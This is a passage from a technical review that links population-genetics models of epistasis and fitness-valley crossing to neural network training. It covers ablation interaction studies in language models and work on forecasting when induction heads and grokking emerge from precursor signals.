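If the first mutation lowers fitness by 2%, $p_1$ falls to about 0.0002 and the wait rises to about 50,000 generations. Weissman and colleagues simulated populations with these values of $N$, $\mu_0$, $\mu_1$ and $s$, varying how much the first mutation lowered fitness, and the average waits closely matched their theory.

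Their formulas for other population sizes give these approximate waits, with everything else unchanged:

| Population size | Harmless first mutation | First mutation costs 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000,000 generations | 3,200,000 generations |
| 10,000 | 50,000 | 500,000 |
| 100,000 | 5,000 | 50,000 |
| 10,000,000 | 200 | 500 |

Large populations cross fitness valleys much faster, so an order of mutations that the simplest model treats as impossible may only be slow. This matters for the antibiotic landscape because bacterial populations can be enormous. Weissman and colleagues suggest that large populations might often gain a trait that needs two mutations before one that needs a single mutation, because there are many more possible pairs of mutations than single ones.

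How long a trait takes to evolve depends on the fitness of the intermediates as well as the number of mutations. Suppose a trait needs three mutations instead of two, the third arises at the same rate as the second, and only the full set is beneficial. In a population of 100,000, the third mutation raises the wait from 5,000 to about 35,000 generations if the intermediates are harmless, and from 50,000 to about 25 million generations if each intermediate is 2% less fit than the original.

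These formulas assume asexual reproduction. Weissman, Feldman and Fisher found in *The rate of fitness-valley crossing in sexual populations* that a little mixing of genes between individuals can shorten the wait by up to several orders of magnitude, because it brings separate mutations together. Too much mixing lengthens the wait by breaking up successful combinations.

### What the wait looks like from inside

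In the example with a harmless first mutation, most of the wait is for a successful family to begin. Each generation has the same small chance of starting one, so the waiting times are approximately exponentially distributed. With an average of 5,000 generations, about a tenth of populations would succeed within 530 generations, and another tenth would still be waiting after 11,500. A population that has gone 5,000 generations without starting a successful family would still wait another 5,000 on average.

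A successful family lasts about 350 generations on average before the second mutation arises, which gives some warning. But only one new carrier in 500 starts such a family, so finding the first mutation would usually be a false alarm. The number of carriers is more informative, because a family that reaches about 500 members is very likely to produce the full trait, although it is still only 0.5% of the population. If the first mutation reduces fitness by 2%, successful families last only about 50 generations, so the warning is shorter even though the whole wait is ten times as long.

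### Predictable gains from unpredictable mutations

The models so far require detailed knowledge of particular mutations, but researchers can sometimes predict adaptation without it. In *Global Epistasis Makes Adaptation Predictable Despite Sequence-Level Stochasticity*, Sergey Kryazhimskiy and colleagues (2014) let 64 closely related strains of yeast evolve in the laboratory. Strains that began less fit tended to improve faster.

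Sequencing 104 of the evolved yeast clones showed that a strain's starting genes did not constrain which mutations it acquired later. Experiments that deliberately combined mutations showed that beneficial ones had consistently smaller effects in fitter strains. The mutations affected various biological processes, but each one's benefit depended mainly on how fit the yeast already was.

This pattern is called global epistasis. Schulte, Alqatari and colleagues (2025), in *Functional bottlenecks can emerge from non-epistatic underlying traits*, describe its usual mathematical form. Each mutation $i$ adds a fixed amount $h_i$ to an underlying trait $E$, and fitness is a curved function of the total:

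$$F = \phi(E), \qquad E = \sum_i h_i$$

Suppose $\phi(E) = 1 - e^{-E}$ and each mutation adds 1 to $E$. The first mutation raises fitness by 0.63, the second by 0.23 and the third by 0.09, regardless of which mutations they are. A researcher who knows the curve can predict the next gain from current fitness alone. Fitting this model also takes far fewer measurements. For 100 possible mutations, it has about 100 effects to estimate, plus the shape of the curve, while a model with a separate interaction for every pair has 4,950 interactions to estimate.

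If the curve always rises, a mutation that increases the trait is beneficial in every genetic background. So there is no sign epistasis, and the mutations can accumulate in any order. This explains how the rate of improvement can be predictable when the order of mutations isn't. It also means that strong epistasis doesn't by itself imply prerequisites.

A threshold can restore constraints on the order of mutations. Schulte and colleagues reanalysed an experiment on a fluorescent protein whose red and blue forms differed by 13 mutations. The original researchers had measured all 8,192 combinations and found only a narrow passage of working proteins between the two colours, which they attributed to specific interactions among the mutations. Schulte and colleagues showed that a model in which every mutation adds a fixed amount to a single trait often produces the same kind of passage.

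A threshold for success can force mutations into a fixed order even when their effects on the underlying trait don't interact. Suppose that a protein glows blue when the trait is above 0.6, glows red when it is below −0.6, and doesn't work in between. The trait starts at 0.9, and three mutations change it by −0.2, −0.2 and −1.4. The protein stops working if the large mutation comes first, because the trait falls to −0.5, or if both small mutations come first, because it falls to 0.5. The large mutation therefore has to come second, although it changes the trait by the same amount in any order.

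### Inferring order from many tumours

Cancer researchers usually can't rerun a tumour's evolution or build every combination of mutations. They typically have one sample per tumour from many patients. These samples show which mutations were present but not when they arose, so researchers use accumulation models to estimate the order.

If mutation B needs mutation A, tumours with B should almost always have A, while many tumours will have A without B. In one common type of model, the conjunctive Bayesian network, an arrow from A to B means that B can accumulate only after A. If several arrows point to B, it needs all of those earlier mutations. Once they are present, the wait for B is random, with an average rate specific to B. A computer program searches for the arrows and rates that best fit the samples, allowing for some errors in the data.

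Suppose mutation A arrives at a rate of 0.1 per year, and mutation B arrives at 0.2 per year once A is present. On average, A arrives after 10 years and B arrives 5 years later, at 15 years. Samples without dates give only relative rates, so researchers need dated samples, or another way to estimate the tumours' ages, to estimate waiting times in years.

In a mutual hazard network, one mutation multiplies the rate at which another occurs, rather than being strictly required for it. Mutation A might make mutation B arrive ten times as fast, or half as fast. This is often more realistic, because many earlier mutations help later ones without being the only route to them.

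The arrows are easy to misread. Imagine 500 early tumours and 500 late ones, in which A and B arise independently:

| | Tumours with A | Tumours with B | Tumours with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 100 | 10 | 2 |
| Late | 450 | 250 | 225 |
| All | 550 | 260 | 227 |

Overall, 55% of the tumours have mutation A, compared with 87% of those with mutation B. This difference arises only because older tumours have had more time to gain both mutations, but it makes B appear to depend on A. Accumulation models usually account for differences in age by treating the time of sampling as random, but they can still infer false dependencies if they assume the wrong distribution of sampling times.

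An arrow is evidence of dependence only under further assumptions. The tumours must follow the same rules, because two subtypes of a cancer with different typical mutations can produce an arrow that applies to neither. Tumours must not lose mutations after gaining them. The mutations must not affect which tumours reach the dataset, as they might if tumours with both A and B are more likely to cause symptoms. Researchers must also have measured any mutation or other condition that promotes both A and B. Finally, the model must allow the right kind of dependence. If B can follow either A or C, a network that requires both before B will describe the process incorrectly.

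B can occur in a cell without A even when the arrow from A to B is correct. Tumour samples mainly reveal mutations that have spread to many cells, so they may miss B if it often arises without A but disappears because it brings no benefit alone. To check, researchers have to put B into cells that lack A and see whether those cells outgrow their neighbours.

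## Do models of epistasis carry over to a network in training?

Models of epistasis carry over only partly to a network in training. The definition of epistasis applies exactly, and researchers have measured it between the parts of trained networks. The formulas for how long a population takes to evolve a new trait don't carry over, because gradient descent strengthens many parts at once, while selection can only use the mutations that happen to arise. Nobody appears to have used a model of epistasis to forecast a capability jump before it happened, though the experiment is feasible.

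The comparison pairs each term from section 7 with something in a network:

| In genetics | In a network | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Mutation | Part of a circuit | Researchers have to decide what counts as a part |
| Fitness | Negative loss | The result depends on the data used to measure the loss |
| Earlier mutation that makes a trait more likely | Prerequisite circuit | Only experiments during training can identify one |
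| Population | One set of weights | There are no variants for selection to compare |

The biologist Frank (2026) draws the same comparison in *Generalization as the great leap in evolvability*, treating the connections that regulate genes as parameters and the fitness landscape as the counterpart of the loss. Frank thinks landscapes help with local questions such as epistasis, but don't explain how organisms come to cope with new environments.

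### Explaining a network by its history

Naomi Saphra argued for an evolutionary view of neural networks in *Interpretability Creationism*, a 2023 essay in The Gradient. A structure in a finished network may be vestigial, like the human tailbone, or a side effect of training. It may also have mattered mainly because later structures needed it, as a complex eye needs light sensing first. Saphra therefore proposed repeating any analysis of a finished model on several earlier checkpoints.

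One of Saphra's own projects shows why. Text classifiers trained with different seeds fell into clusters that generalised differently. Checkpoints showed that the models most central to a cluster became more firmly attached to it as training continued, which suggests that one cluster was not just a set of slower runs that would later join the other. Some other models did move to the better cluster.

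Saphra's later essay *The Parable of the Prinia's Egg* explains how ablating a finished model can mislead. Removing a structure may do damage only because the rest of the network has become entangled with it. It may also do no damage even though the network needed the structure earlier, as an animal might evolve webbing for gliding before it evolves wings. In an interview for Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*, Saphra gave the example of neurons in image classifiers that respond strongly to a single class, such as cats. Networks did better when researchers prevented these neurons from developing, even though the neurons look essential.

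This is a research method, and the grammar experiment in section 2, from a paper Saphra co-wrote, shows that it works. It makes no quantitative predictions, such as the step at which a capability will appear or how much one part speeds up another.

### The mathematics the two fields share

Let $x_i$ be $+1$ if mutation $i$ is present and $-1$ if it is absent. Any fitness landscape for three mutations is then a sum of eight terms:

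$$F = c_0 + c_1x_1 + c_2x_2 + c_3x_3 + c_{12}x_1x_2 + c_{13}x_1x_3 + c_{23}x_2x_3 + c_{123}x_1x_2x_3$$

The numbers $c$ are called Walsh coefficients. Each is the average, over all eight combinations, of $F$ times the matching product of $x$'s. *Walsh coefficients and circuits for several alleles* (2024) explains that the terms with one $x$ describe the average effects of single mutations, those with two describe pairwise epistasis averaged over the third mutation, and the term with all three describes three-way epistasis. The learning targets in section 5 were sums of the same products, with input bits in place of mutations.

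Consider two landscapes:

| Mutations present | Fitness if all three are needed | Fitness if an odd number is needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 8 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 8 | 8 |

In the first, all eight coefficients equal 1. The second is a parity, $F = 4 + 4x_1x_2x_3$, so it has no terms with one or two mutations.

The first landscape is hard for a population that starts without mutations, because neither the first nor the second mutation brings any benefit, whereas on the second landscape any single mutation is enough to reach maximum fitness.

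Now suppose that the $x$'s are input bits and $F$ is the answer a network has to learn. The case that was harder for the population is now the easier one. In the first case, the average answer is 2 when $x_1 = +1$ and 0 when $x_1 = -1$, so each bit alone gives some information about the answer. In the second, the average is 4 either way, so no single bit does. The learner sees examples of all eight combinations, while the population sits at one of them and can test only its neighbours. A result about learning targets therefore doesn't carry over to landscapes just because both use the same expansion. A network assembling a circuit is in the population's position, because it has only one combination of parts at a time.

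Researchers often summarise a fitness landscape by adding up the squared coefficients of each interaction order. *Universality classes of interaction structures for NK fitness landscapes* (2017) warns that this summary can't reveal sign epistasis, which blocks some sequences of mutations. Take two mutations, each coded as +1 when present and −1 when absent. The coefficients $c_1 = c_2 = 5$ and $c_{12} = 4$ give totals of 50 for the first order and 16 for the second, and both mutations always help. The coefficients $c_1 = 7$, $c_2 = 1$ and $c_{12} = 4$ give the same totals, but the second mutation raises fitness by 10 when the first is present and lowers it by 6 when the first is absent. A forecaster would need the individual coefficients to distinguish these cases.

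### What evolution and gradient descent both find hard

Valiant (2009), in *Evolvability*, avoids the mismatch between learners and populations by treating evolution itself as learning. The inputs are conditions an organism meets, such as which proteins are present in a cell, and the target $f$ is the best response to each. An organism whose response is $r$ has the performance

$$\text{Perf}(r) = \sum_x f(x)\, r(x)\, D(x)$$

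where $D(x)$ is how often condition $x$ occurs, and both responses are $+1$ or $-1$. The performance is 1 if the organism always responds correctly and 0 if it does no better than chance.

In each generation, the population tests a limited number of variants on a limited number of experiences. If some variants are clearly better than the current version, one of them takes over. Otherwise, one that is about as good takes over. A class of targets is evolvable if this process gets close to any target in the class, from any starting point, without the population or the number of generations growing exponentially with the number of inputs.

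Valiant proved that rules of the form "respond when these conditions all hold" are evolvable by adding, dropping or swapping one condition at a time, if every combination of inputs is equally common. Parities are not evolvable, because partial solutions do no better than chance, as in section 5.

The connection with neural networks runs through correlational statistical queries. A learner limited to these never sees individual examples. It can only ask for the average of $g(x)\,y$, where $y$ is the correct answer and $g$ is a function it chooses, and the reply may be wrong by up to a tolerance $\tau$. *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms* (2020), a survey, reports that a class is evolvable if and only if such a learner can learn it. Gradient descent on squared error uses the same kind of information, since the gradient for a weight $\theta$ in a network $N$ is

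$$\mathbb{E}\left[N(x)\frac{\partial N(x)}{\partial \theta}\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[y\,\frac{\partial N(x)}{\partial \theta}\right]$$

The answers appear only in the second term, which is a correlation. *On the hardness of learning under symmetries* (2024) notes that one query per weight is therefore enough to estimate the gradient.

Walsh coefficients explain why both fail on parity. The correlation between a query $g$ and a parity is one of $g$'s Walsh coefficients, and the squares of these coefficients add up to at most 1, so a query can have a correlation of $\tau$ or more with at most $1/\tau^2$ parities. With a tolerance of 0.01, each query can detect at most 10,000 of the 3.9 million four-bit parities from section 6. The learner may therefore need about 390 queries, and answering each one that precisely takes roughly 10,000 examples.

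The shared hardness applies to idealised versions of both processes. Ordinary training can in principle escape it, because it uses small batches of actual examples. Abbe, Kamath and colleagues proved in *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (2021) that gradient descent can imitate any algorithm that learns from examples if the gradients are precise enough for the batch size, though their proof uses specially constructed networks. *Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit* (2024) gives a more practical result, showing that using the same examples twice can supply information that correlational queries miss.

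Valiant also suggests that evolution reaches complex mechanisms despite this limit by going through stages, in which the results of earlier stages, together with the environment, make the next target evolvable. This is close to a prerequisite, and to the staircase in section 5. But the theory separates feasible targets from infeasible ones and does not predict when the next stage will occur.

### Measuring epistasis inside a network

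In *Structure is not mechanism* (September 2026), Tzanakakis, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares measured epistasis directly in DNABERT-2, a model trained to fill in hidden stretches of DNA. They removed rows of feed-forward weights, where each row produces one number in its layer's output. Removing one row raised the loss by 0.0218, and removing another raised it by 0.0064. Removing both raised it by 2.0400, which is 2.0118 more than the sum of the separate effects.

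The sign needs care, because section 7 measured what mutations add and this experiment measured what removals cost. The table compares the result with three imaginary pairs of parts that are together worth 2 units of loss:

| Relationship | Remove A | Remove B | Remove both | Joint effect minus sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Both needed | 2 | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| Either is enough | 0 | 0 | 2 | +2 |
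| The DNABERT-2 rows | 0.0218 | 0.0064 | 2.0400 | +2.0118 |

The two rows look like backups for each other rather than steps in a circuit that needs both. If we treat the numbers as a fitness landscape and start with neither row, whichever comes first brings nearly all the benefit. A plateau would arise if the first row brought little benefit without the second.

*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) makes the same distinction between components in a chain, whose joint effect is smaller than the sum of their separate effects, and components with overlapping functions, whose joint effect is larger. In a GPT-2 circuit for comparing numbers, removing two feed-forward layers separately lowered the score by 0.374 and 0.517, a total of 0.891. Removing both together lowered it by 1.107, which suggests overlap. In another GPT-2 circuit, *Conditional Co-Ablation* reports a joint effect of 1.30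 for a set of main and backup heads whose separate effects add up to 0.67.

Tzanakakis and colleagues found a stranger interaction in SmolLM2, a language model. Removing one row raised the loss by 287% and removing another raised it by 2.2%, but removing both raised it by only 2.1%. This is sign epistasis, because the second row is slightly useful in the intact model, but once the first row is gone, removing the second repairs nearly all the damage. A programming error could produce the same pattern, so they repeated the measurements with independent code and got identical values. They present both cases as proof that such interactions exist in particular models, not as evidence of how common they are.

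Interactions can also be weak. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) measured complete landscapes of 12 neurons, each covering all 4,096 combinations, in three small language models. The models answered two-step questions, such as naming the villain opposed to the main character of *The Lion King*. Giving the 12 neurons the activity they had on the simpler question, who the main character is, usually changed the answer from "Scar" to "Simba". A scaled sum of the neurons' separate effects explained 84% to 90% of the variation among combinations, and only 22 of 2,112 pairs interacted strongly.

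### Why a finished model doesn't reveal its history

None of these experiments shows how the parts interacted while they were forming. Removing a part from a finished network doesn't recreate an earlier stage of training, because the other parts have since adapted to it. The German detector in section 2, for example, became important to a skill the model had already learned without it. In DNABERT-2, the same loss values could result whether one row formed first and the other later became its backup, or the two developed together.

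An interaction that mattered during training may also have disappeared, like the one between the recall circuit and the temporary attention aid in section 1.

Epistasis also depends on the size of the intervention. When Tzanakakis and colleagues halved both rows instead of removing them, the epistasis fell from 2.0118 to 0.0528. If the interaction had been proportional to the product of the two reductions, it would have fallen only to about 0.50. Gradient descent takes small steps, so the effects of small changes are more relevant to training than the effects of deleting a part.

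Blount and colleagues dealt with a similar problem by reviving frozen bacteria and letting them evolve again. The equivalent for a network is to copy an early checkpoint, strengthen or weaken one part of the copy, and continue training both the original and the copy on the same data.

### Where the mapping fails

Selection acts on variants that already exist, while gradient descent changes all the weights at once. In the first landscape above, where all three mutations are needed, a population gets no benefit from the first mutation alone. In the toy model from section 5, with all three parts at 0.01, the slope for each part is only 0.0001, but all three slopes point in the right direction, so training can follow them.

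This difference isn't absolute. *On the Multidimensional Random Subset Sum Problem* (2022) describes a method that trains networks with a standard equation from population genetics, which adjusts the probabilities of different gene variants. Earlier work proved that this update indirectly carries out backpropagation, the usual way of calculating gradients. So a population with plenty of variation can behave much like gradient descent. The difference is greatest when mutations are rare, as the models of mutational order in section 7 assume.

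A training run also has only one lineage. Population size, which changed the waits in section 7 by factors of thousands, has no counterpart, and the network can't combine useful parts from two competing versions of itself. Developers do merge separate models by averaging their weights. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (Gilestro, 2026) compares this merging to sexual reproduction and applies population genetics to generations of models. The analogy may fit better there, but that work concerns inheritance between models, not how a circuit forms within one run. Gilestro tested whether epistasis harms merging, but only in a simulation of inheritance, and calls the harm a hypothesis for language models.

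Finally, a geneticist can identify a mutation before measuring its effect, but a circuit doesn't come already divided into units. In Yavuz's experiment, two non-overlapping sets of neurons could each change the answer in 17 of the 28 cases where the full group did. There is also more than one way to make a part "absent." In a separate test on capital cities, setting 12 neurons to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, but giving them their values from other questions had almost no effect. Two researchers could therefore measure different landscapes in the same network if they removed the parts differently.

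### How the wait grows with each missing part

In large populations with rare mutations, *A general multi-scale description of metastable adaptive motion across fitness valleys* (2021) gives the time to cross a wide valley as being of the order of

$$\frac{1}{K\mu^L}$$

where $K$ sets the population size, $\mu$ is the mutation rate and $L$ is the number of mutations needed to cross. Each additional mutation multiplies the wait by something proportional to $1/\mu$. The networks in section 5 follow a similar pattern, but with different quantities in place of the mutation rate:

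| System | What sets the increase | Effect of one more part in the earlier examples |
|---|---|---|
| Population, harmful intermediates | Mutation rate and cost of the intermediates | 500 times longer |
| Population, harmless intermediates | Mutation rate and final benefit | 7 times longer |
| Toy network, parts starting at 0.01 | Starting size of the parts | About 50 times longer |
| Network learning a hidden parity | Number of input bits (100) | About 100 times longer |

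The population examples cover the step from two mutations to three, and the toy network covers the step from three parts to four. A forecaster can take from them that the wait may rise steeply with each missing part, but has to estimate how steeply from the network being trained.

The order of events also differs. *The pace of evolution across fitness valleys* (Gokhale, Iwasa and colleagues, 2010) compares populations that must acquire mutations in one fixed order with populations that can acquire them in any order. Neither case fits the toy network, because all its parts grow at the same time.

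Even the choice of what to measure, a valley's width or its depth, depends on the model. *Metastable Evolutionary Dynamics* finds that a population is most likely to escape through the narrowest valley, the one that needs the fewest mutations, rather than the shallowest. In *The semantic landscape paradigm for neural networks*, Gokhale (2023) describes training as moves between internal algorithms and assumes that the wait before a move grows exponentially with how much worse the next algorithm is, which would make depth decisive. But Gokhale based this assumption on an analogy with physics and did not derive it from how networks train.

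The time left is also easier to predict in the toy network than in a population crossing a valley. As section 7 explained, the time a population has already waited usually doesn't help predict the time left, although *The competition between simple and complex evolutionary trajectories in asexual populations* (2014) finds that this approximation fails in very large populations. In the toy network with three parts, the time left is approximately $1/a$, where $a$ is the current size of each part, so about 50 units of time remain when each part is at 0.02 and about 20 when each is at 0.05.

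### The experiment that would test it

Other theories have got further than epistasis. *A Percolation Model of Emergence* (2024) compares learning to the sudden joining up of a random network of links, but leaves open whether the model can predict emergence in real language models. *The Kinetics of Training* (2026) does make predictions, which an epistasis model has to beat. It borrows the theory of how crystals start to form and, with all its constants fixed in advance, forecast when induction would emerge in six further models. The median error was 5%, and no error exceeded 25%.

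The induction circuit is also the best place to start, because researchers already know its three parts: recording the previous token at each position, matching, and copying. They would need to score each part by its function rather than by head, since different seeds use different heads. Each score should be continuous and come from a test that works even when the other parts are missing.

The interactions to fit are the effects of each part on the growth of the others. Early in training, before the loss has changed much, a simple version is

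$$\log \frac{da_i}{dt} = k_i + \sum_j b_{ij} \log a_j$$

where $a_i$ is the strength of part $i$ and $k_i$ is a constant. To estimate $b_{ij}$, researchers would double the strength of part $j$ in a copy of an early checkpoint, train the copy and the original for a few hundred steps on the same data, and compare how fast part $i$ grows. If it grows twice as fast, $b_{ij}$ is 1, as in the toy model. If nothing changes, $b_{ij}$ is 0. Doubling two parts together would show whether the model also needs three-way terms, and disturbing unrelated heads equally would provide a control.

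After fitting these numbers on one set of seeds, the researchers would freeze them. For each new run, they would measure the parts at a single checkpoint where copying is still at chance, then publish a prediction of the step at which copying will reach half its final accuracy. Some new runs should use different data, such as text with fewer repeated phrases. *Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly* uses Pythia models of several sizes trained from ten random starting points, which could be a harder test if the researchers don't look at the later checkpoints before making their predictions.

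The forecasts should be more accurate than the crystal-formation model, the average time from the earlier seeds, and the same equation with all interactions between different parts set to zero. The last comparison matters most for the analogy, because if removing the interactions doesn't make the forecasts worse, the parts are useful precursors but epistasis adds nothing.

The model should also predict the results of interventions it hasn't seen, such as the clamping experiments by Singh and colleagues in section 2. A precursor that accompanies the jump without causing it could forecast the jump well in ordinary runs and still fail this test. If the interactions are real, they should show which part to supply to make the jump happen earlier and which to block to delay it.

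## Can the timing of a jump be forecast from its precursor?

Yes, but so far this has been shown for only one capability in small models. When a two-layer transformer learns to copy repeated phrases, the step at which its previous-token heads appear predicts when copying will emerge in that run. In the best test to date, the forecasts typically came about 1,000 steps before the jump, and the jump fell within the predicted interval in 24 of 25 blind forecasts.

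A precursor alone is not enough to forecast a jump. In a language where previous-token heads were useful for something other than copying, the same rule gave a false alarm in every run that could not learn to copy. Rules fitted to one kind of training often failed on another.

### What counts as a forecast

Researchers have found many signals that come before a jump, but few have scored them as forecasts. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, sets out how to do so. Researchers need to define the jump in advance, in a way that doesn't depend on how the run turns out. Howe at first dated emergence to when a model reached half of its own best score. In one set of Pythia checkpoints, an outlier late in training distorted the best score and therefore the date, so Howe switched to the same fixed score for every run.

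The lead time is the number of steps between the alarm and the jump. It means little without a false-alarm rate, because a rule that raised the alarm at step 1 of every run would never miss a jump and would always be early. To measure false alarms, researchers need runs in which the capability never appears. Howe built runs in which the capability could not form, because if a run merely stopped too soon, the capability might have appeared later and the alarm might have been right.

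A forecast should also come with a calibrated interval. If a researcher issues 90% intervals, about nine in ten should contain the step at which the capability emerges.

### A date from the training settings

One way to forecast induction heads needs no precursor. Aoyama and Wilcox proposed in *Predicting the Formation of Induction Heads* (2025) that two training settings predict when the heads form. One is the batch size $B$, the number of sequences the model sees at each update, and the other is the context size $C$, the number of tokens in each sequence. In a fuller version written with Schneider, *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, the number of updates before the heads start to form is

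$$U = \frac{574{,}000}{B^{0.37}\, C^{0.62}}$$

Doubling the batch size cuts the wait by about 23%, and doubling the context size cuts it by about 35%. Varying the model size from 50 million to 7 billion weights made no detectable difference.

The Pythia models were trained with batches of 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens each, so the equation predicts about 390 updates, or 0.82 billion tokens. Howe found almost no induction in the Pythia checkpoints at 1.07 billion tokens and strong induction at 2.1 billion. The prediction is therefore somewhat early, but close.

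Across 35 models, the predicted and observed numbers of tokens had a correlation of .986. The correlation is this high partly because both numbers are a count of updates multiplied by the same batch and context sizes, which varied enormously between models. On models left out of the fit, which are a better test, the equation explained between 77% and 93% of the variation in when the heads formed.

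Whether induction heads form at all depends on how repetitive the text is. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider generated artificial text, controlling how often tokens reappeared and how often a reappearing token was followed by the same token as before. When 10% of tokens were reappearances, induction heads formed if the next token matched at least 30% of the time. At a 10% match rate, they never formed, however often tokens reappeared.

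The heads don't seem to need a burst of special examples just before they appear. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) found that the examples that most influenced them were spread evenly through training. The heads kept developing when experimenters masked 95% of the examples in the window where the heads normally emerge. This fits an equation that depends on how much data the model has seen.

The equation gives only one emergence time for each combination of settings, so it can't predict differences between seeds. In a check with three seeds per configuration, the standard deviation between seeds was about 2% to 16% of the emergence time. *Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly* argues more broadly that nobody can predict exactly when a capability will appear within a single run.

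### Thirty runs that differ only in their seed

Howe's main experiment is a counterexample. It trained 30 two-layer transformers with identical settings on an artificial language in which phrases recurred at varying distances, so a model couldn't succeed by always looking back a fixed number of tokens. Copying counted as having emerged when repetition lowered the loss by at least 2 on two tests in a row. A drop of 2 means the model gave repeated tokens about 7.4 times as much probability.

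Copying emerged between steps 5,650 and 7,400, depending on the run. The alarm was the step at which a first-layer head's previous-token score, which measures how much of its attention goes to the token just before, reached 0.10. The alarms came in nearly the same order across runs as the copying did (rank correlation .977). The alarm came a median of 975 steps before copying emerged, about 15% of the time to emergence, and this lead varied only between 825 and 1,125 steps.

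A threshold on the training loss ranked the runs equally well, with the same correlation of .977. But even though Howe chose the best threshold with hindsight, its median lead was only 50 steps, so it detected the jump as the jump began. A high correlation is therefore not enough to make a signal useful, and Howe now requires researchers to report both correlation and lead.

The models' gradual early improvement at copying was essentially uncorrelated with the timing of the jump (−.03). Measuring part of the circuit thus gave information that testing the behaviour did not, as in section 1's example of two checkpoints that both score zero.

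Howe measured the forecast errors on 15 of the runs, used them to build intervals, and tested the intervals on the other 15. The intervals were typically 300 steps wide and contained the step where the jump occurred in all 15 test runs. Without the precursor, a forecast based only on the results of earlier seeds would have needed an interval about six times as wide, roughly 1,750 steps, to cover all 30 runs.

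Copying could not form in another 15 runs. Ten used the same language without repetition, which left nothing to copy. Five used single-layer models, which never form induction heads, as *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* had found. None of the 15 triggered an alarm. In the runs without repetition, the highest previous-token score was 0.061. Howe had expected previous-token heads to form there anyway, but the models could predict the language from the current token alone, so those heads would not have helped.

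These runs are evidence about forecasting, but they don't show whether copying depends on previous-token heads, because Howe blocked copying and observed the heads. Testing the formation claim in section 1 requires blocking the heads to see whether copying still develops.

### From a fixed delay to a proportion

For the blind tests, Howe published the rule before the new runs existed and scored it once. The first version of the rule predicted that copying would emerge between 825 and 1,125 steps after the alarm. It worked on a wider model with less repetition in its training data and on a language with different word-pair statistics.

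Howe then tried to break the rule that emergence follows the alarm by about 975 steps. Halving the learning rate made the delay 2.27 times as long, and halving the batch size made it 2.35 times as long. The rule had worked earlier only because the first two tests hadn't changed the overall pace of learning much.

What stayed roughly constant was a proportion. Across 80 runs, the alarm came at a median of .843 of the time to emergence, with a range of .739 to .898. If the alarm comes at step $t$, the forecast is therefore

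$$1.19\,t, \quad \text{with an interval from } 1.11\,t \text{ to } 1.36\,t.$$

Howe found this pattern only after seeing the data, so it needed its own blind test, at a learning rate that no earlier run had used.

| What was new in the blind test | Rule | Intervals that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Wider model, less repetition | Fixed delay | 10 of 10 |
| Different language | Fixed delay | 9 of 10 |
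| Different learning rate | Proportion | 5 of 5 |

These tests produced no false alarms on blocked runs. The third test had only five intervals, and all five would be correct about a third of the time even if the true rate were only 80%.

If the alarm comes at step 5,500 with the original settings, the proportional rule forecasts that copying will emerge at about step 6,545. If someone halves the learning rate and the alarm comes at step 12,000, the forecast is step 14,280.

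| Alarm | Interval from the fixed delay | Interval from the proportion |
|---|---|---|
| Step 5,500, original settings | 6,325 to 6,625 | 6,105 to 7,480 |
| Step 12,000, half the learning rate | 12,825 to 13,125 | 13,320 to 16,320 |

With half the learning rate, the delay would be about 2,200 steps, so copying would emerge near step 14,200. Only the proportional rule forecasts this correctly, but its intervals are much wider than the fixed delay's. At the original settings, its interval is 1,375 steps wide, not much narrower than the 1,750 steps that covered all 30 seeds. The proportional rule is therefore better than the fixed delay when the pace of learning has changed, but worse when the settings are the same.

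If a lower learning rate slows all of training by the same factor, the ratio between the times of the alarm and the jump stays the same. This would be true of any two milestones, whether or not one depends on the other, so a constant proportion is not very surprising. Howe has no explanation for the value of .843, but suggests that competition between things the network could learn may be involved. In section 5's toy model, the proportion depended on the number of parts and on how early researchers could detect them, so there is little reason to expect .843 for other capabilities.

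### When previous-token heads have another use

An early part of a circuit may be better evidence about the rest of the training data than about the capability that later uses it (section 5). Howe tested this weakness with a "trap" language, in which the best prediction for the next token depended on the previous token as well as the current one, so previous-token heads were useful even when there was nothing to copy.

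The original alarm falsely went off between steps 650 and 4,400 in all ten runs in which copying could not form. The behavioural signal, an early improvement at copying, also gave temporary false alarms in two of ten runs when used alone.

Requiring both signals at the same test solved the problem. Howe had fixed this combined rule in advance, and it gave no false alarms in the ten blocked runs of the trap language or in the ten runs without repetition from the original experiment. In the ten trap runs that learned to copy, it ranked the emergence times in the correct order, with a median lead of 1,900 steps. Early behaviour had been useless for timing in the first language, but here it helped distinguish previous-token heads that would soon support copying from those that wouldn't.

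The combined rule can't raise an alarm until the behaviour has begun to change, so it would give no warning of a capability that showed no improvement before its jump.

Across the whole project, the appropriate version of the alarm gave no false alarms in 33 blocked runs, which is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 9%. This result also depends on knowing which version is appropriate. A forecaster who had tested only the first language would have had good reason to trust the original alarm, but would have been wrong every time in the second language.

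### What failed on grokking

Howe developed these methods on grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and only much later suddenly learns to handle new ones. The 466 runs used modular arithmetic (arithmetic with remainders) and handwritten digit recognition. In some runs, interventions changed the timing of the jump by a factor of up to about 100.

Forecasting worked well when the new runs resembled the old ones. A forecaster that combined several measurements gave a median lead time of 10,400 steps on new seeds, about 60% of the delay before the network generalised. In a later set of fresh runs, the median lead time was 18,000 steps.

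Forecasting worked much less well when the training changed. The weight norm, which measures the overall size of the weights, is a common signal for grokking. Howe fitted forecasters to ordinary runs and tested them on runs where an intervention had disturbed the usual link between the weight norm and generalisation. The median lead time from the weight norm fell to zero. The combined forecaster also failed, because the intervention disturbed the measurements that had kept its false alarms low. A simpler probe of what the network had learned still gave lead times of 4,400 to 16,400 steps, but was prone to false alarms when blocked runs resembled successful ones.

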